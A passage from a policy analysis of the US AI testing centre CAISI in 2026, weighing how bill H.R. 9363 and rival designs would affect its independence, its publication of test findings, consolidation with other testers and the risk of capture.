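CAISI still publishes on Chinese models' hacking abilities but no longer on their censorship, and the public learns almost nothing from its tests of American models. Its text about Kimi K3 refers to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them, though the GLM-5.2 report had named its American comparisons a week earlier. The Associated Press went too far in November when it wrote, in a story published by ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", because at least two assessments had come out after the June order.

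### Would a law have protected CAISI?

The events of 2026 show political control over CAISI's leaders and publications, but not that anyone changed a test result. CAISI continued testing, but none of the findings in its later reports would embarrass anyone in Washington, so we can't tell from them whether an embarrassing finding would have been published unchanged. The account of informal reporting to a White House office comes from two anonymous former officials, and the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about it.

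Supporters of H.R. 9363 argue that a statute would make CAISI harder to push around. The bill's text offers some protection, but not against the things that actually happened:

| Event in 2026 | What H.R. 9363 would have changed |
|---|---|
| The White House removed Collin Burns after four days | Very little. The commerce secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
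| The administration told CAISI to stop publishing | Very little. The director "may" publish assessments but doesn't have to |
| Officials began reporting informally to the White House | Something. The law would place the centre in NIST, but the White House could still ask for informal reports |
| The intelligence director took charge of AI policy | Something. CAISI's director would have a right to take part in any White House process on AI policy |

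The bill's most useful safeguard is its yearly report to Congress, which would have to compare American and Chinese AI and describe new capabilities that affect national security. A White House that disliked CAISI's assessments could keep them off the website. But it could keep the subject from Congress altogether only by breaking the law or persuading the commerce secretary to write a very vague report.

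The bill could make secrecy about American models more durable, because it bars the centre from publishing information a developer has provided unless the developer agrees. CAISI needs no such consent to test a Chinese model that anyone can download. The law would therefore preserve today's pattern, in which foreign companies' weaknesses are public and American companies' mostly aren't. A fair argument for the restriction is that developers might stop volunteering their models if the results could be published.

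The other designs do no better on independence. The Great American AI Act draft doesn't protect the director from dismissal. Its fees would go into a separate account that the centre could spend from without another vote in Congress, which would make the centre harder to defund. S. 2938 puts the energy secretary in charge, and the president can dismiss the energy secretary at will, as with the commerce secretary. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, so the White House can't simply dismiss their scientists, although it can cut the work. The security agencies publish so little that outsiders wouldn't notice if they were ordered to stop testing.

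Britain's involvement may be the better protection against suppression of test findings. Its AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, so officials in Washington couldn't have suppressed the findings on their own. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI keep sharing information and staff with foreign institutes, except those in hostile countries. The British government could be reluctant to publish findings that annoyed the White House, but it would at least have them.

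### Influence and money from the White House

Not everyone thinks CAISI should keep its distance, because closeness to the president could bring it influence and money.

The first half of that argument has good support. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the June ban, while the British institute has much closer ties to its government. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, Transformer reports. Last year the institute appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director.

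But those ties are personal. Leung can take a finding to the prime minister without the prime minister's office deciding what the institute publishes. Under the plan Reuters described in October, three senior CAISI officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. If it went ahead, CAISI's leaders would have the attention of one of the men who reportedly told the centre to stop publishing, but they would also answer to him.

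The evidence that White House control would bring CAISI more money is weaker. The administration requested a large increase for 2027, but it did so before anyone reported that CAISI's staff were answering to the White House, so the new arrangement can't be the reason. A president can request more money for CAISI without changing whom its staff report to. Congress also controls the appropriation, and the House set the $20 million ceiling in H.R. 9363.

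H.R. 9363 suggests a way to get the influence without the control. The director would have a right to take part in White House discussions and could send findings to the National Security Council without going through the commerce secretary. In June that might have put CAISI's results in front of the people arguing about Mythos and Fable, though it couldn't have ensured that they read them.

### The case for one testing body

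The strongest reason to consolidate is that expertise is scarce. S. 2938 would require its programme to start within 90 days, and the programme would probably begin by hiring CAISI's staff. A single body could instead build a team large enough to handle two big releases in the same month.

The counterargument is that moving many of these experts into one organisation would make them less useful. A nuclear weapons designer is useful to AI testing because of the work going on around them at a weapons laboratory, and would be less useful after five years in an office at NIST. A merger also doesn't raise anyone's pay, so the 15 special salaries in H.R. 9363 might do more for recruitment than a merger would.

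A single contact would also help developers, who now have to deal with several offices. Some government officials believed EO 14409 had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Gizmodo.

A developer could deal with a single contact, even with several agencies testing its model, if CAISI's agreements covered every agency that needs the model. This would cost much less than a merger. It would work only if the NSA was willing to use CAISI's agreement, and no law requires that. A coordinator with the authority to make agencies use it would therefore be useful.

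Supporters of consolidation also want clearer responsibility. When two members of Congress wanted to know why CAISI's findings had disappeared, they wrote to different officials. Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios at the White House, and Khanna wrote to Lutnick at Commerce. Khanna set a deadline of September 1, but in November the Associated Press was still reporting the halt as unexplained.

That confusion is real, but merging CAISI with other testers wouldn't resolve it. Both letters concerned one small centre, and the uncertainty was about who gives it orders. Consolidation would also have to settle who directs the tester, and none of the bills does that.

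A single tester would also not make it clear who acts on the results. H.R. 9363 denies CAISI any power to regulate, and under the Great American AI Act draft the centre would refer cases elsewhere. Under S. 2938, the department could punish a developer for not taking part but not for having a dangerous model. Every design leaves the hardest decision, whether to stop a release, to somebody other than the tester. That is probably right, but officials could still blame each other after a disaster.

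### The case against

Opponents worry first that consolidation would create a single point of failure. If CAISI had been the government's only tester in 2026, its leadership changes and the order not to publish would have affected the only body with expertise in AI testing. Instead, the NSA could continue with its own benchmark.

The best reply is that the NSA could not replace what was lost during the halt, because the public needed an agency that would publish, and the NSA doesn't. A second agency under the same president also could not resist the same order. The NSA is still a useful check on technical mistakes, provided someone at CAISI has the clearance to compare results.

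Specialist knowledge is harder to replace. Each agency that might house a merged tester has different strengths: NIST in measurement, Energy in nuclear weapons and computing, and the NSA in hacking. Transformer notes that the State and Defense departments have their own expertise in diplomacy and military uses. Whichever agency took over testing would tend to test best for the dangers it already understood. An NSA-led tester might give little attention to biology, which EO 14409 also leaves out.

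Supporters of consolidation can answer that the chosen agency could borrow the expertise it lacks from other agencies, as CAISI does now. But TRAINS has published no finished joint assessments in two years, which weakens that answer. Borrowing works when managers at the lending agency see it as part of their job. A law requiring the Energy Department to supply nuclear experts to CAISI for a set number of tests would make the answer much more convincing, but H.R. 9363 requires only that CAISI consult the department.

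Disruption would badly affect such a small centre, and either H.R. 9363 or the Great American AI Act draft would change its name again. H.R. 9363 allows 180 days to define which AI systems the law covers, and leading companies might release three new models in that time. The draft's three-year term is worse, because experts who left a company to join the centre would know that its legal basis might expire before their first promotion.

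But CAISI has faced disruption even without being moved. Khanna pointed out that it had no permanent director while Chinese developers were releasing stronger models. A statute might help it recruit by showing that Congress wants it to last. This is a much stronger argument for H.R. 9363, which leaves the centre where it is, than for moving it to another department.

The last objection is capture, meaning that a tester comes to serve the interests of someone it should be checking. A tester in Commerce risks this because the department has a duty to promote American business. The fees in the Great American AI Act draft would add to the risk, because large developers would help pay for the centre that assesses them, as thrifts once paid for the Office of Thrift Supervision.

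That comparison is a little unfair to the draft. A thrift could take its fees to another supervisor, but an AI developer couldn't choose a different federal centre. The draft also requires the centre to set its fees by public rule and keep them no higher than its costs. A developer could best pressure the centre by withholding its next model, which it could do under a voluntary system whether or not the centre charged fees.

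Moving the tester elsewhere would mostly change who might capture it. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and would want to stay on good terms with them. The Defense Department buys AI for its own use, and in 2026 it was in a bitter dispute with one of the main developers. The NSA might value a model's ability to break into computers. A White House office would face electoral pressure. Capturing several testers would be harder than capturing one, but only if they answered to different people and at least one could publish without the others' approval.
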